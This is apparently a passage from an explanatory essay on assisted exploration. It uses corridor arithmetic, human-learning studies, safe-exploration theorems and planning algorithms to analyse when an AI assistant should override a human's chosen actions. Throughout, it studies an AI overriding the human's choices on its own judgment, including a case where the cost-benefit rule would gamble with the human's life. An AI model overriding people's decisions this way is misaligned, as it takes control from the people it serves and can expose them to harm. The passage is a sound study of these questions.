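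A bad override also does less harm in a bandit. It loses one round's reward, and the next evening the human has the same restaurants to choose from. With several states, an override can move the human away from something good they were about to reach and reduce their reward for the rest of the episode.

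## When is an override worth what it disrupts?

A bad override can spoil the rest of an evening, but the next evening starts from home again, and the human keeps anything they learned on the way. Whether an override is worth the disruption therefore depends mostly on how many evenings, or episodes, remain for the human to use what they learned.

Suppose $n$ episodes remain, counting the current one. Let $J_k$ be the reward the human can expect in the $k$-th of them if the assistant overrides now, and $J_k^0$ the reward they can expect if it doesn't. The override is worth making when

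$$\underbrace{J_1^0 - J_1}_{\text{reward given up now}} \;<\; \underbrace{\sum_{k=2}^{n} \big(J_k - J_k^0\big)}_{\text{better choices later}}$$

The assistant bases these expectations on its beliefs about the rewards and about how the human learns. The obvious drawback of an override is the reward given up now. The gain on the right-hand side is smaller if the human learns less from an imposed action than from a chosen one, or if the override hides a proposed action that the assistant needed to see. If the override leads to a state from which there is no return, the right-hand side can become permanently negative.

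Nobody appears to have measured these quantities for real people in an episodic MDP. For idealised humans in the corridor, we can calculate them with simple arithmetic. The human experiments below use simpler tasks, and the theorems about irreversible harm come from work in which the AI is the learner.

### Five overrides or fifteen

We ignore the human's whims for now and assume that the human learns a map. They remember where each action led and what reward it gave, and they use this to plan ahead. In one episode, the assistant replaces "leave" with "go on" five times, and the human reaches the last room, which gives a reward of 1. They now know the whole route and the rewards along it. In the next episode, they compare 0.95 for walking to the end with 0.1 for leaving, and they walk to the end without needing any more overrides.

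The Q-learner from the first section stores a table of estimates and has no map. Here it uses no discounting and a learning rate of 1, so each new experience completely replaces the old estimate. On the first trip, the estimate for going on reaches its previous maximum of 0.09 in rooms one to four, where leaving still has the higher estimate. It rises above that maximum only in room five, to $-0.01 + 1 = 0.99$.

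In the second episode, the human therefore proposes to leave in each of the first four rooms, and the assistant has to override all four proposals. In room five, the human continues without an override. The step from room four into room five raises the estimate in room four to $-0.01 + 0.99 = 0.98$, so in the third episode the human needs help only in the first three rooms.

| Episode | Overrides | Where the human changes their mind | New estimate for going on there |
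|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Room five | 0.99 |
| 2 | 4 | Room four | 0.98 |
| 3 | 3 | Room three | 0.97 |
| 4 | 2 | Room two | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1 | Room one | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0 | – | – |

That makes 15 overrides over five episodes. In a corridor of $L$ rooms, the map-learner needs $L$ overrides and this Q-learner needs $L(L+1)/2$, so with 20 rooms they need 20 and 210 overrides respectively.

Stopping the overrides early is a bad idea. After 14 overrides, the human has the right estimate in every room except the first, where they still choose to leave. They would then enter room two only on a whim, which has a probability of 0.05 and so takes 20 episodes on average.

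The extra ten overrides don't reduce the human's reward, since all of those trips end with the reward of 1. They matter if the human dislikes being steered, or if the assistant can make only a limited number of overrides.

### How bad may the last room be?

So far we have assumed that the last room is worth visiting, but the assistant doesn't know this. Suppose the human is a map-learner with 100 episodes left, and the assistant believes that the room is worth 1 with probability 0.01, $-c$ with probability 0.01, and 0 otherwise.

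If the room is worth 1, the human earns 0.95 instead of 0.1 in all 100 episodes, starting with the forced one. The expected gain is

$$0.01 \times 100 \times 0.85 = 0.85.$$

If it isn't, the human has walked five rooms for nothing and missed the 0.1 for leaving, which makes a loss of 0.15. They won't go back, so they lose this only once. With the chance of something worse added, the expected loss is

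$$0.99 \times 0.15 + 0.01\,c = 0.1485 + 0.01\,c.$$

The override is worthwhile if $c$ is below about 70. This threshold is surprisingly high, since the trip is a mistake 99 times in 100 and the harm in the worst case can be nearly 70 times the benefit of the best case on any one evening. The override can still be worthwhile because the human can repeat a good discovery and avoid repeating a bad one.

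With $n$ episodes left, the same sum gives

$$c < 0.85\,n - 14.85.$$

| Episodes left | Largest $c$ at which overriding pays |
|---|---|
| 17 or fewer | None, even if the room is harmless |
| 20 | 2 |
| 50 | 28 |
| 100 | 70 |
| 200 | 155 |
| 1,000 | 835 |

An assistant should therefore override early or not at all. This fits the behavior of Chan and colleagues' trained bandit assistants, which explored first and then stopped overriding the human.

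The threshold is sensitive to the assumed probabilities of reward and harm. If the chance of a reward of 1 is 0.005 rather than 0.01, the limit on $c$ falls from 70 to 28. If instead the chance of harm is 0.02, the limit falls from 70 to 35. The assistant cannot improve either estimate by watching this human before the first visit, so it would have to use other evidence, such as other people's experience in similar corridors.

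Random actions also lower the threshold. A human who keeps picking actions at random a tenth of the time, as in the original example, will reach the end in only 77 per cent of later episodes. The threshold then drops to about 51, unless the assistant keeps correcting slips after it can tell that the human likes the room.

### Where to look after the first visit

In preemptive interaction, the assistant acts before the human proposes anything, so each override hides the action the human would have proposed. This does no harm on the first trip down the corridor, but it can do a lot on later trips. If the assistant takes the map-learner down the corridor a second time without checking whether the human would go alone, it repeats the loss of 0.15 in 99 cases out of 100, and in one of them it repeats the loss of $c$ as well. It should hold back in room one and see what the human does.

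After a single trip, the Q-learning human leaves from room one whatever the last room was worth, because only the estimate in room five reflects that value. An assistant that took the leaving as a sign of dislike would give up on a discovery worth 0.85 per episode. To learn whether the human likes the last room, the assistant has to use four more overrides to bring the human back to room five, then let the human choose.

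If the human dislikes the last room, they leave from room five with $0.1 - 0.04 = 0.06$. The 0.04 lost to the second look lowers the limit on $c$ only from 70 to 66. Seeing the proposed action before deciding wouldn't let the assistant avoid this trip, since the human proposes an action for room five only when they are in it.

One look may not be enough either. Suppose the human, back in room five, goes on. Someone who found a reward of 1 does that with probability 0.95, and someone who didn't does it on a whim with probability 0.05. The reward was very unlikely to begin with, so the probability that the human found it is now

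$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.16.$$

It takes a second such choice to reach 78 per cent and a third to reach 99.

### People learn less from imposed choices

Experiments on people suggest that a forced step isn't equal to a chosen one, although the arithmetic so far treats them as equal. In the experiments described here, the forcing was never done by an AI.

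The most directly useful of them, *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning* (Sidarus, Palminteri and Chambon, 2019), measured learning rates. In it, 20 participants pressed a left or a right button. One button paid off 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, and these odds swapped without warning. On some trials the participants chose freely, and on others an arrow showed which button they were to press. The same odds applied to both kinds of trial. The experimenters told participants to learn equally from both and warned them that disobeying the arrow would reduce their earnings.

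Sidarus and colleagues then fitted eight versions of the Q-learning model to the choices. The best-fitting version had three separate learning rates. People learned most from free choices, less from instructions to press the button they already thought was better, and least from instructions to press the one they thought was worse. The learning rate for free choices was 1.09 standard deviations higher than for instructions people disagreed with, a large difference, and 0.60 higher than for instructions they agreed with.

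This is awkward for assisted exploration because any override that changes the human's action replaces it with one they think is worse. Every useful override is therefore the kind these people learned least from.

In the corridor, if the Q-learner's learning rate stayed at 1 for their own choices but fell to 0.5 for overridden ones, the assistant would need 16 overrides over six episodes instead of 15 over five. If the rate for overridden choices fell to 0.2, it would need 24 over eight. The damage is small because each override only has to lift an estimate above 0.1. After that, the human takes the step by choice and learns from it at the full rate.

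The override works partly because the last room is much better than leaving. If that room were worth 0.2 instead of 1, one forced visit at half strength would raise the estimate in room five to only 0.095, and the human would still leave. A human who ignored imposed outcomes altogether would learn nothing from any number of overrides.

A second experiment suggests that overrides disrupt good discoveries most. *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia* (Niv, Langdon and Radulescu, 2015) describes a study by Cockburn and colleagues in which people learned the values of six options by choosing between pairs of them. Between these free choices, they saw pairs from a second set of six and had to take the option the experimenters had marked. The marked choices copied the free ones trial by trial, so any simple learning model would give matching options in the two sets the same value.

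When the participants later had to choose between an option they had picked and an equivalent one they had been forced to take, they preferred the one they had picked. They did so only for the three options that won more often than they lost. Cockburn and colleagues attribute this preference to a stronger learning signal in the brain when a free choice turns out well. Niv and colleagues point out that people may be more attentive when the choice is theirs, which would also fit the data.

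Attention is plausibly part of it. In *My choice, my actions*, Giersiepen, Schütz-Bosbach and Kaiser (2024) used recordings of brain activity during a learning task and found that people monitor the outcomes of their own choices more closely just because the choice was theirs, not because those outcomes are more useful to them. If the same is true of overrides, explaining to the human how informative a forced step will be may not do much to make them pay attention to its outcome.

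Some evidence may also favour the assistant. *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), from the École normale supérieure in Paris, summarises another study led by Chambon. In four experiments with about a hundred people in all, participants won or lost money after making free choices or choices the experimenters imposed. They gave wins more weight than losses after free choices, but weighted the two equally after imposed ones.

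A person who keeps choosing the same restaurant will therefore tend to overrate it, because each good dinner there counts for more than each bad one. They judge the restaurant the assistant picked more fairly, but they compare it with the one they overrate. This bias may not be an error the assistant should correct, since virtual agents with it did best on the same tasks in simulations that ENS also reports.

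Learning a concept is less like the corridor than learning a reward is, but the finding is similar. Markant and Gureckis, in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, compared people who chose which examples to look at with people who were shown the same examples in the same order. The two groups performed differently, in ways that depended on the structure of the problem. MacDonald and Frank (2016) repeated the comparison and again found an advantage for people who chose their own examples. One likely reason is that people pick examples that test their current guess, and these are less useful to someone with a different guess.

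The same could happen in the town. A newcomer who turns left to find out whether the river is that way learns something either way. If the assistant makes the turn while they are wondering about something else, they may hardly notice the river.

None of this shows how large the effect would be with an actual assistant. Pressing a button because an arrow points to it is dull, and the arrow had no record of being right. Someone whose assistant had already found them two good restaurants might pay more attention to the third.

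### What happens when the AI only advises

If imposed experience teaches people less, an AI could instead suggest an action and let the human decide. Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, tested this with 52 people recruited online. Each played a 30-pull game with six slot machines that paid between 0 and 4 points a pull. Before each pull, they said which machine they wanted, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice.

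The participants played alone and with four advisers. Two were ε-greedy, one exploring 10 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent. The third used UCB, a standard method that adds a bonus to the estimates of machines it has rarely tried. The fourth used a version of UCB whose bonus shrinks to zero by the last pull, so it explores early and exploits late.

| Player | Average regret when playing alone |
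|---|---|
| UCB with a shrinking bonus | 22 |
| UCB | 23 |
| Humans | 23 |
| ε-greedy, 10 per cent exploration | 36 |
| ε-greedy, 90 per cent exploration | 40 |

How well an AI plays alone is evidently a poor guide to how much it will help a person. People paired with the shrinking-bonus adviser did better than either did alone. Plain UCB is only one point worse than that adviser when each plays alone, but people's regret was 6 points higher with UCB. The 10 per cent ε-greedy adviser by itself is 13 points worse than UCB, but people did about as well with either.

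People switched to the AI's suggestion on the spot only about 4 per cent of the time, or roughly once per game, but the advice had a delayed effect. When playing alone, they took 5.4 pulls on average to choose a machine that the shrinking-bonus adviser would have suggested, but fewer than 2 when they could see its suggestions.

Pandya and colleagues also sorted the players by hand into 21 who explored first and then settled, and 31 who kept trying everything at a steady rate. In the first group, 57 per cent got their best score with the shrinking-bonus adviser, which also explores first and then settles. In the second group, only 16 per cent did, while 39 per cent did best with the 10 per cent ε-greedy adviser. The evidence is weak because the researchers grouped the players after looking at their data, but the pattern resembles the results of simulations by Chan and colleagues, where assistants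 usually did best with the kind of human they had trained on.

These advisers saw every reward, so the study doesn't show what an assistant without that information could do. It does suggest a reason to override when an option lies several steps away. Suppose the human in the corridor follows 4 per cent of suggestions to go on. Counting the times they go on by whim, they go on with probability 0.088 in each room and reach the end about once in 190,000 episodes.

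That estimate understates the value of advice because it leaves out the delayed effect, which was the main one. But the delayed effect is harder to interpret. People who saw the suggestions could check them against the rewards, whereas the human in the corridor has nothing to check them against until the fifth step. If the human became willing to continue before then, it would be because the assistant had influenced them, not because they had learned anything about the last room. That raises the question of whether an assistant should shape what people want.

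### Losses that no restart repairs

In the corridor, a human who finds something terrible in the last room loses $c$ once and starts the next episode in room one. Real harm can be permanent. Suppose instead that a bad last room kills the human, so there are no later episodes. The human then loses the reward of 0.1 they would have received in each of the remaining 99 episodes, or 9.9 in total. This is well below the threshold of 70, so by the rule above the assistant should override, even though the human is as likely to die as to find anything good.

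Most people would reject that conclusion, which comes from valuing a life at 99 small rewards. More generally, suppose the human's current habit earns $b$ per episode. With equal chances of a permanent improvement to 0.95 and a permanent drop to 0, and many episodes remaining, the gamble raises expected reward whenever $0.95 - b > b$, or $b < 0.475$. The less reward someone's life seems to hold, the more readily the assistant will gamble with it. Avoiding this requires setting $c$ according to what the harm would mean to the person, which the assistant cannot observe.

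A learner that starts out ignorant can't reliably avoid irreversible harm, however clever it is. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example. In the first state, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and changes nothing. Action $b$ leads to a second state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the learner does. In another world, $a$ and $b$ are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in will do badly in at least one of them. No amount of data helps, because the learner can only tell the worlds apart by taking an action that might trap it in the second state.

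This problem is easy to miss in episodic settings. Kosoy notes that algorithms with good regret guarantees for episodic problems tend to enter every trap they encounter, which is harmless only if someone resets the world afterwards.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a stronger result about thorough explorers. They consider agents in worlds that never restart, and call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every world that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from wherever it has ended up. This standard is lenient, because an agent that has fallen into a pit can still meet it by getting as much reward as is possible from there.

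Cohen and colleagues prove that, for such an agent, any event either happens or permanently moves out of the agent's reach, with probability 1. The theorem assumes that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward for ever. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or what they call incapacitated, meaning so restricted that it couldn't get itself destroyed if it tried.

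The proof has two steps:

1. Pick any risky plan, and imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the agent has tried the plan one more time, after which it pays the maximum for ever. Nothing the agent has seen can rule this world out. Since the agent must do well in every computable world, it has to try the plan again. The same argument applies after that attempt, so the agent tries the plan infinitely often.
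2. If each attempt has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, the probability of surviving $k$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which goes to zero.

A human and an assistant who choose each action together, based on their joint experience, count as one such agent. The theorem therefore covers any pair that is thorough enough, whichever of them does the exploring.

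The second step also applies to the bandit timetable of Chan and colleagues, which never stops forcing visits to every restaurant. If one restaurant kills one diner in a thousand and the assistant sends a human there a thousand times, the human survives with probability 0.37. A timetable that never ends will eventually kill them, and making the forced visits rarer only delays the death.

The way out is to stop exploring, and Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that does so because it weighs the expected loss from exploring against the expected gain. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards, and there is an even chance that the date never comes. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected reward from 0.5 per step to 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, another try would lower it to at most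 0.455, so the agent never tries again, even though it may miss the higher reward. An assistant that applies the corridor's cost-benefit rule behaves the same way.

### Asking someone who knows

A learner facing irreversible harm can also get help from someone who knows the dangers. In theoretical work on this, the AI is the learner and the human is the guide.

In Kosoy's version, the AI can either act or hand the step to an advisor and watch. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that they never take an action that destroys long-run value and that they take a best action with at least some small probability, but they can otherwise perform poorly. The AI knows the reward function and has a finite list of hypotheses about the dynamics and the advisor. It repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current belief, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while. Before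 each step, it checks whether the advisor might take the planned action in the current state under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If so, the action must be safe, and the AI takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

The guarantees depend on how far ahead the AI looks, which is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps for a discount factor $\gamma$. The regret is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$ and the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. For 10,000 steps, that is on the order of 1,000 units of regret and 10 delegations, leaving out factors that grow with the number of hypotheses.

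Cohen and colleagues allow any computable world, not just those on a finite list. At each step, their agent, Mentee, lets a mentor choose the action with a probability that depends on how much Mentee expects to learn. They prove that this probability goes to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

Another test of Mentee used a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a one-in-five chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise wandered at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and three thorough explorers, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of its steps.

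In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) allow infinitely many states, arguing that a real agent never meets exactly the same situation twice. Their agent can measure how similar two states are, and it asks the mentor for help when the current state is unlike any it has seen. Over $T$ steps, both its regret compared with the mentor and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than $T$.

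The regret bound gets worse quickly as states take more numbers to describe. With $d$ numbers, it grows like $T^{(2d+1)/(2d+2)}$. Over a million steps, again ignoring constants, that averages 0.03 per step for $d = 1$ and 0.32 for $d = 5$.

In assisted exploration the roles are reversed, and these guarantees no longer hold because they all require a guide who can avoid disaster. The assistant in the corridor knows where every action leads, but whether a place is a disaster depends on the rewards, which the assistant can't see. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two one-way doors, one to heaven and one to hell, and a learner who can't tell them apart. The assistant likewise knows that both doors lock behind the human, but not which one leads to hell.

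The assistant also cannot treat the human as its advisor, because advice helps only if the advisor knows which actions are safe. Kosoy's rule would let the assistant force only actions that the human might take anyway, since a sane advisor's actions are supposed to be safe. But the human in the corridor might take any action on a whim, including a fatal one, so an action isn't safe just because they might take it. If the human were more cautious and never went on, the rule would forbid the assistant from forcing them to, which is the only override that could help them.

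An assistant that knows the dynamics can still work out whether there is a way back from a state without seeing any rewards, because that depends only on the dynamics. It could then restrict its overrides to steps the human can undo and leave irreversible steps to the human. It would never push the human into a state they can't leave, whether that state is bad or good.

The check can also miss dangers that the state description leaves out. If the state records only which street corner the newcomer is on, there will appear to be a safe way home from every restaurant in town, even one serving shellfish that the newcomer doesn't yet know they are allergic to.

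## How can the best moment to override be computed?

To decide whether to override, the assistant must predict how much reward the human will earn if it steps in and how much they will earn if it doesn't. In the corridor, it can calculate both with a few lines of arithmetic. In a larger environment, it needs a general method, and the usual one is to treat everything the assistant can't see as a hidden part of the state, keep probabilities over its possible values, and plan with those probabilities.

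Researchers have tested such methods on bandits and on humans who already know their goal. The algorithm at the end combines ideas from these methods to decide when to override in an MDP, but nobody appears to have tested it.

### A game in which nobody knows the goal

Chan described the problem as a game between a human and an assistant. The reward parameters $\theta$, which set the reward for every action in every state, are drawn at random at the start. In the town example, $\theta$ is the newcomer's taste in food. The human and the assistant then act and see each other's actions. They share one reward in the sense that the assistant aims to maximize the human's total, but only the human observes the reward.

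In the older model from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), called an assistance game, the human sees $\theta$ before the first move. Chan points out that this is a special case of his game in which the human's first reward reveals $\theta$. A method for solving his game would therefore also solve assistance games, but a method for solving assistance games would not necessarily solve his.

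The game can also model overrides if its rules use the assistant's action whenever the assistant picks one and the human's action otherwise.

### The human's memory is part of the hidden state

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the decision-maker can't see the whole state and acts on a belief about the hidden part. Chan turns his game into a POMDP whose state has three components:

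$$(s, \theta, \varphi)$$

Here $s$ is the world state, which the assistant sees, $\theta$ is the goal, and $\varphi$ is the human's memory, or whatever they carry over from one step to the next. For a Q-learner, $\varphi$ is the table of estimates. Planning must account for $\varphi$ because two newcomers with identical tastes will make different proposals if only one of them has tried the new restaurant.

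Planning for both players at once is intractable in general because, as Chan notes, it would take doubly exponential time. Assistance games allow a shortcut in which an imaginary coordinator gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each goal. But with two actions and 100 possible goals there are $2^{100}$ such rules, and exact POMDP methods take time exponential in the number of options the coordinator has. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) concludes that the shortcut works only for very small games.

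Chan's more useful theorem assumes that the assistant knows how the human chooses actions and how their memory changes. The assistant's problem is then an ordinary POMDP in which it chooses only its own actions. This POMDP has $|S| \cdot |\Theta| \cdot |\Phi|$ states, where $\Theta$ and $\Phi$ are the sets of possible goals and memories.

Its size depends almost entirely on the memory. For the map-learner in the corridor, it's enough to record how far they have ever got, which has six possible values. With five rooms and three possible values for the last room, that makes 90 states. The Q-learner has ten estimates, and if we round each of them to one of 100 values, there are $10^{20}$ possible memories. Chan expects real people to remember far less than the full history of play, which would reduce the number of states.

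The belief changes in two stages on every step. When the human proposes $h$, the assistant reweights each combination of goal and memory by how well it predicted the proposal:

$$b(\theta, \varphi) \;\leftarrow\; \frac{b(\theta,\varphi)\,\pi(h \mid s, \varphi)}{\sum_{\theta',\varphi'} b(\theta',\varphi')\,\pi(h \mid s, \varphi')}$$

After action $a$ has led to state $s'$, the assistant works out what the human would now remember under each possible goal:

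$$\varphi \;\leftarrow\; U\big(\varphi,\, s,\, a,\, r(s,a;\theta),\, s'\big)$$

$U$ is the human's learning rule. The assistant never sees the reward, but it can calculate what the reward would have been for each $\theta$.

The goal doesn't appear in $\pi(h \mid s, \varphi)$ because it affects proposals only through the human's past rewards. So before the first visit to the last room, every possible value of the room gets the same weight, and the assistant can't learn the room's value by watching.

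All of this requires a good $\pi$ and a good $U$, and it's not obvious how to get them. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) try to learn $U$ from recordings of people getting used to something new, such as a robot arm. They look for the learning rule that makes the recorded actions most probable, assuming that people act almost optimally given their current beliefs.

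Computing the best moment to override exactly is intractable because the person's beliefs change at every step, and each change creates a new planning problem. Tian and colleagues avoid this by approximating the physics as linear and the reward as quadratic, which gives a formula for the person's action. In a user study, a robot arm that planned with a model learned with these approximations helped people get better at operating it.

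That is encouraging, but the arm was teaching people how it moves, which a robot's designers can know in advance, while nobody can know the newcomer's taste beforehand. The model also assumes that the person doesn't plan around the robot's interventions. That assumption fits an override the human hardly notices better than one they resent.

Planning is much simpler if the robot already knows the payoffs, as in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), because only the human's knowledge changes from round to round.

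### Tea or coffee, day by day

Chan's tea-and-coffee game is small enough to solve by hand. Each morning for 15 days, the assistant makes tea, makes coffee, or leaves it to the human. The drink the human likes is worth 1 and the other 0. If the human makes the drink, that takes 0.1 off its value. Each drink is equally likely to be the favourite, and if the assistant makes the drink, it doesn't find out what the human would have chosen.

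Suppose the human starts with no preference and learns their taste from a single cup. The rewards below are averages over the two possible tastes.

| What the assistant does | Day 1 | Day 2 | Each later day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 13.0 |
| Watches once, then copies | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Makes a drink, watches once, then copies | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 14.4 |

Watching first does very badly, because the human's first choice is random and the assistant repeats it for two weeks. If the human had known their taste all along, the same strategy would have been the best one, earning 14.9. The assistant therefore needs to find out whether the human already knows their taste.

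The pessimist from the first section, who never tries a second drink unaided, needs more help. If the assistant makes one drink and then watches, it learns nothing and earns 7.4. It has to make both:

1. On day 1, it makes coffee.
2. On day 2, it makes tea. One of the two cups was worth 1 and the other 0.
3. On day 3, it leaves the choice to the human, who now asks for the right drink and earns 0.9.
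4. From day 4 on, it makes that drink.

The total is 13.9, compared with an average of 6.0 for the pessimist alone.

A third human learns their taste from one cup but makes the right drink only 80 per cent of the time. Suppose the assistant makes a drink on day 1 and the human picks coffee on day 2. Coffee is then the favourite with probability 0.8, so serving it for the remaining 13 days would earn 10.4 on average. The assistant must decide whether to do that or watch the human choose again.

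Watching on day 3 would not be worthwhile if the assistant had to settle on a drink straight afterwards. Two matching choices would raise the probability to 94 per cent and two conflicting ones would lower it to 50, but the assistant's chance of serving the right drink would still average 80 per cent. However, the assistant can watch a third time after a conflict, and with that option, watching on day 3 brings the expected total for those 13 days to 11.4. A planner that looks only one step ahead would leave out the value of that option. In a sample game that Chan shows, the trained assistant watched this human twice before taking over.

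Chan tried three ways of computing the assistant's strategy:

- Tree search. This used POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), which draws possible hidden states from the belief, simulates what would follow, and spends most of its simulations on the moves that look best.
- A recurrent neural network, which keeps its own running memory of the game. Chan trained it by trial and error in simulated games.
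- A plain network without a memory, whose inputs were counts of how often each player had taken each action.

The first two came close to the best possible result with all three humans, but the plain network failed. Chan doesn't say why, but counts leave out the order of events. The order matters here because a pessimist's request for coffee is informative only if they had already tried the tea.

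### Four arms and fifteen rounds

Chan then moved to a bandit with four arms and 15 rounds, a precursor to the 50-round experiments of 2019. In both, each arm gave a reward of 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. The AI incurred no penalty for leaving the choice to the human, and when it overrode the human, it again did not see what the human would have done.

He trained a separate recurrent network for each kind of human and averaged the total reward over 100,000 games. A perfect player who sees the rewards earns 10.25. The "knowledge gradient" player in the table picks arms as though the next pull were the last one they could learn from.

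| Human | Alone | With the assistant trained for them |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 8.48 | 9.94 |
| ε-greedy | 9.19 | 9.42 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.24 | 9.38 |
| Knowledge gradient | 10.17 | 10.25 |
| Gittins index | 10.25 | 10.25 |

The win-stay-lose-shift player gained the most from the assistant, which closed about four fifths of the gap between that player and a perfect one. The assistant had learned to use the player's reactions as a substitute for the reward. It closed only about a fifth of the gap for the ε-greedy player.

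With so many games, a gain of 0.23 is far too large to be due to chance. Any one person would still not notice it, because the ε-greedy human's total varies by about 3.5 from game to game.

An assistant that plans well can still leave a human worse off if it was trained on a different kind of human. Of the 16 mismatched pairings, 7 left the human better off than alone, 7 left them worse off and 2 made no difference to two decimal places. With the assistant trained for Thompson sampling, the ε-greedy human earned 8.99, less than they earned alone, but the win-stay-lose-shift player did very well, earning 9.95.

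In this bandit, tree search helped the win-stay-lose-shift player but made the other four players do worse. Chan suggests that the much larger set of possible goals may be the reason. That seems right, because the search represented its belief with 2,000 sample states, which allow fewer than seven values per arm when spread evenly over the four unknown probabilities. Chan used the recurrent network for most of the later experiments.

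### Planning for a human who knows the goal

Most work on computing assistance assumes that the human knows what they want. This assumption removes the human's memory from the hidden state, which makes the problem much easier, though it is still hard.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, define a hidden-goal MDP. At the start of each episode the human picks a goal $g$ from a finite list, such as a dish to cook. The human and the assistant then take turns acting, and the assistant sees everything except $g$. The human follows a fixed rule $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, which need not be a good one. After each of the human's actions, the assistant updates

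$$P(g) \;\leftarrow\; \frac{1}{Z}\,P(g)\,\pi(a \mid s, g)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The goal now appears directly in the likelihood, so every action is evidence about it, including the first.

Even so, Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether the assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even when actions have no random effects. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and few computer scientists expect anyone to find a fast way to solve them.

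The proof turns a logic puzzle into a game of assistance. The puzzle is a formula made of several clauses, and a human and an assistant take turns setting its variables to true or false. The human's secret goal is one clause, picked at random. The human sets their variables by tossing a coin, so their moves reveal nothing about the goal. The assistant is rewarded at the end if the secret clause is true. It can guarantee the reward only by making every clause true however the coins land, and deciding whether that's possible is a known PSPACE-complete problem.

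This is a worst case, and Fern and colleagues call such games pathological. The construction also lets the hidden goal affect how the world changes, which it doesn't in the corridor. The theorem therefore doesn't settle how hard the override problem is.

The helper-action MDP is an easier case. For every action the human might take, the assistant has a matching piece of help, such as opening the door the human is about to walk through. If the human would find that action acceptable, they use the help and earn a bonus of 1. Otherwise they ignore it and carry on, losing nothing.

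Finding the very best strategy is still PSPACE-complete here, but a simple one comes close. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that are consistent with everything the human has done, and offers the help that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their prior probabilities. Each refusal cuts the remaining probability at least in half:

- If the offer suited at least half of the remaining probability, the refusal rules all of that out.
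- If it suited less than half, so did the action the human took instead, because the assistant had offered the most widely suitable one. Only the goals that suit the human's action survive.

After $n$ refusals, the remaining goals have a total prior probability of at most $2^{-n}$. The true goal $g$ is always among them, so $n$ can't exceed $-\log_2 P(g)$. On average, the number of refusals is at most the entropy of the goals, which is at most $\log_2 |G|$ for $|G|$ goals. If the newcomer is heading for one of 16 equally likely restaurants, the assistant opens at most four wrong doors.

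No strategy can do much better in general. Fern and colleagues construct a case in which every assistant makes at least $\frac{1}{2}\log_2|G|$ mistakes on average.

The guarantee requires that the human does well without help and recognises good help, and that bad help does no harm. None of these conditions holds in the corridor. The human leaves at once, would refuse the one piece of help that matters, and may find something terrible in the last room. A refusal there also doesn't rule anything out, because it comes from inexperience.

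In practice, Fern and colleagues estimate the goal and then choose an action with little or no looking ahead. In their experiments, deeper search improved the results slightly but took much more computation. Their explanation is that a person with a goal soon reveals it, so the assistant rarely has to act just to gather information. A human who has never seen the last room has no goal to reveal, so looking ahead matters much more for overrides.

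### Advising people with unknown biases

De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, drop the assumption that the assistant knows how the human makes decisions. Their assistant suggests actions but leaves the decision to the human, and it has to infer the human's reward function and biases while helping with a single new problem.

In their model, the human first thinks of an action $a$ and then considers the suggestion $a'$. They switch with probability

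$$\Pr(a \to a') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[\hat{Q}(a') - \hat{Q}(a)]}}$$

$\hat{Q}$ is the human's own estimate of each action's value, bias included, and $\beta$ sets how reliably they choose the better-looking option.

The assistant plans with a version of tree search. Before each simulation, it samples one possible human from its belief, with a particular reward function and particular biases, and uses that human throughout the simulation. Suggestions that different humans would react to differently prove useful in these simulations, because the assistant can infer the human's reward function and biases from the reactions.

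In one test, simulated humans planned a day trip by choosing from 100 sights. About half of them had an anchoring bias and refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Over 75 runs, the assistant led to significantly better trips than every alternative once the human had made 18 choices. A version that could also change the plan directly did so after only 8 choices. Versions that assumed everybody had the bias, or that nobody did, were significantly worse after 11 choices.

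The other test was managing the stock of three products for 50 steps, with simulated managers who were too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand.

| Method | Average reward over 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Human alone | 123.7 |
| Automation that hands control back when unsure | 163.1 |
| Watching the human first, then automating | 165.6 |
| Advice and direct action | 175.0 |
| Advice only | 185.5 |
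| Automation that knows the true reward | 187.6 |

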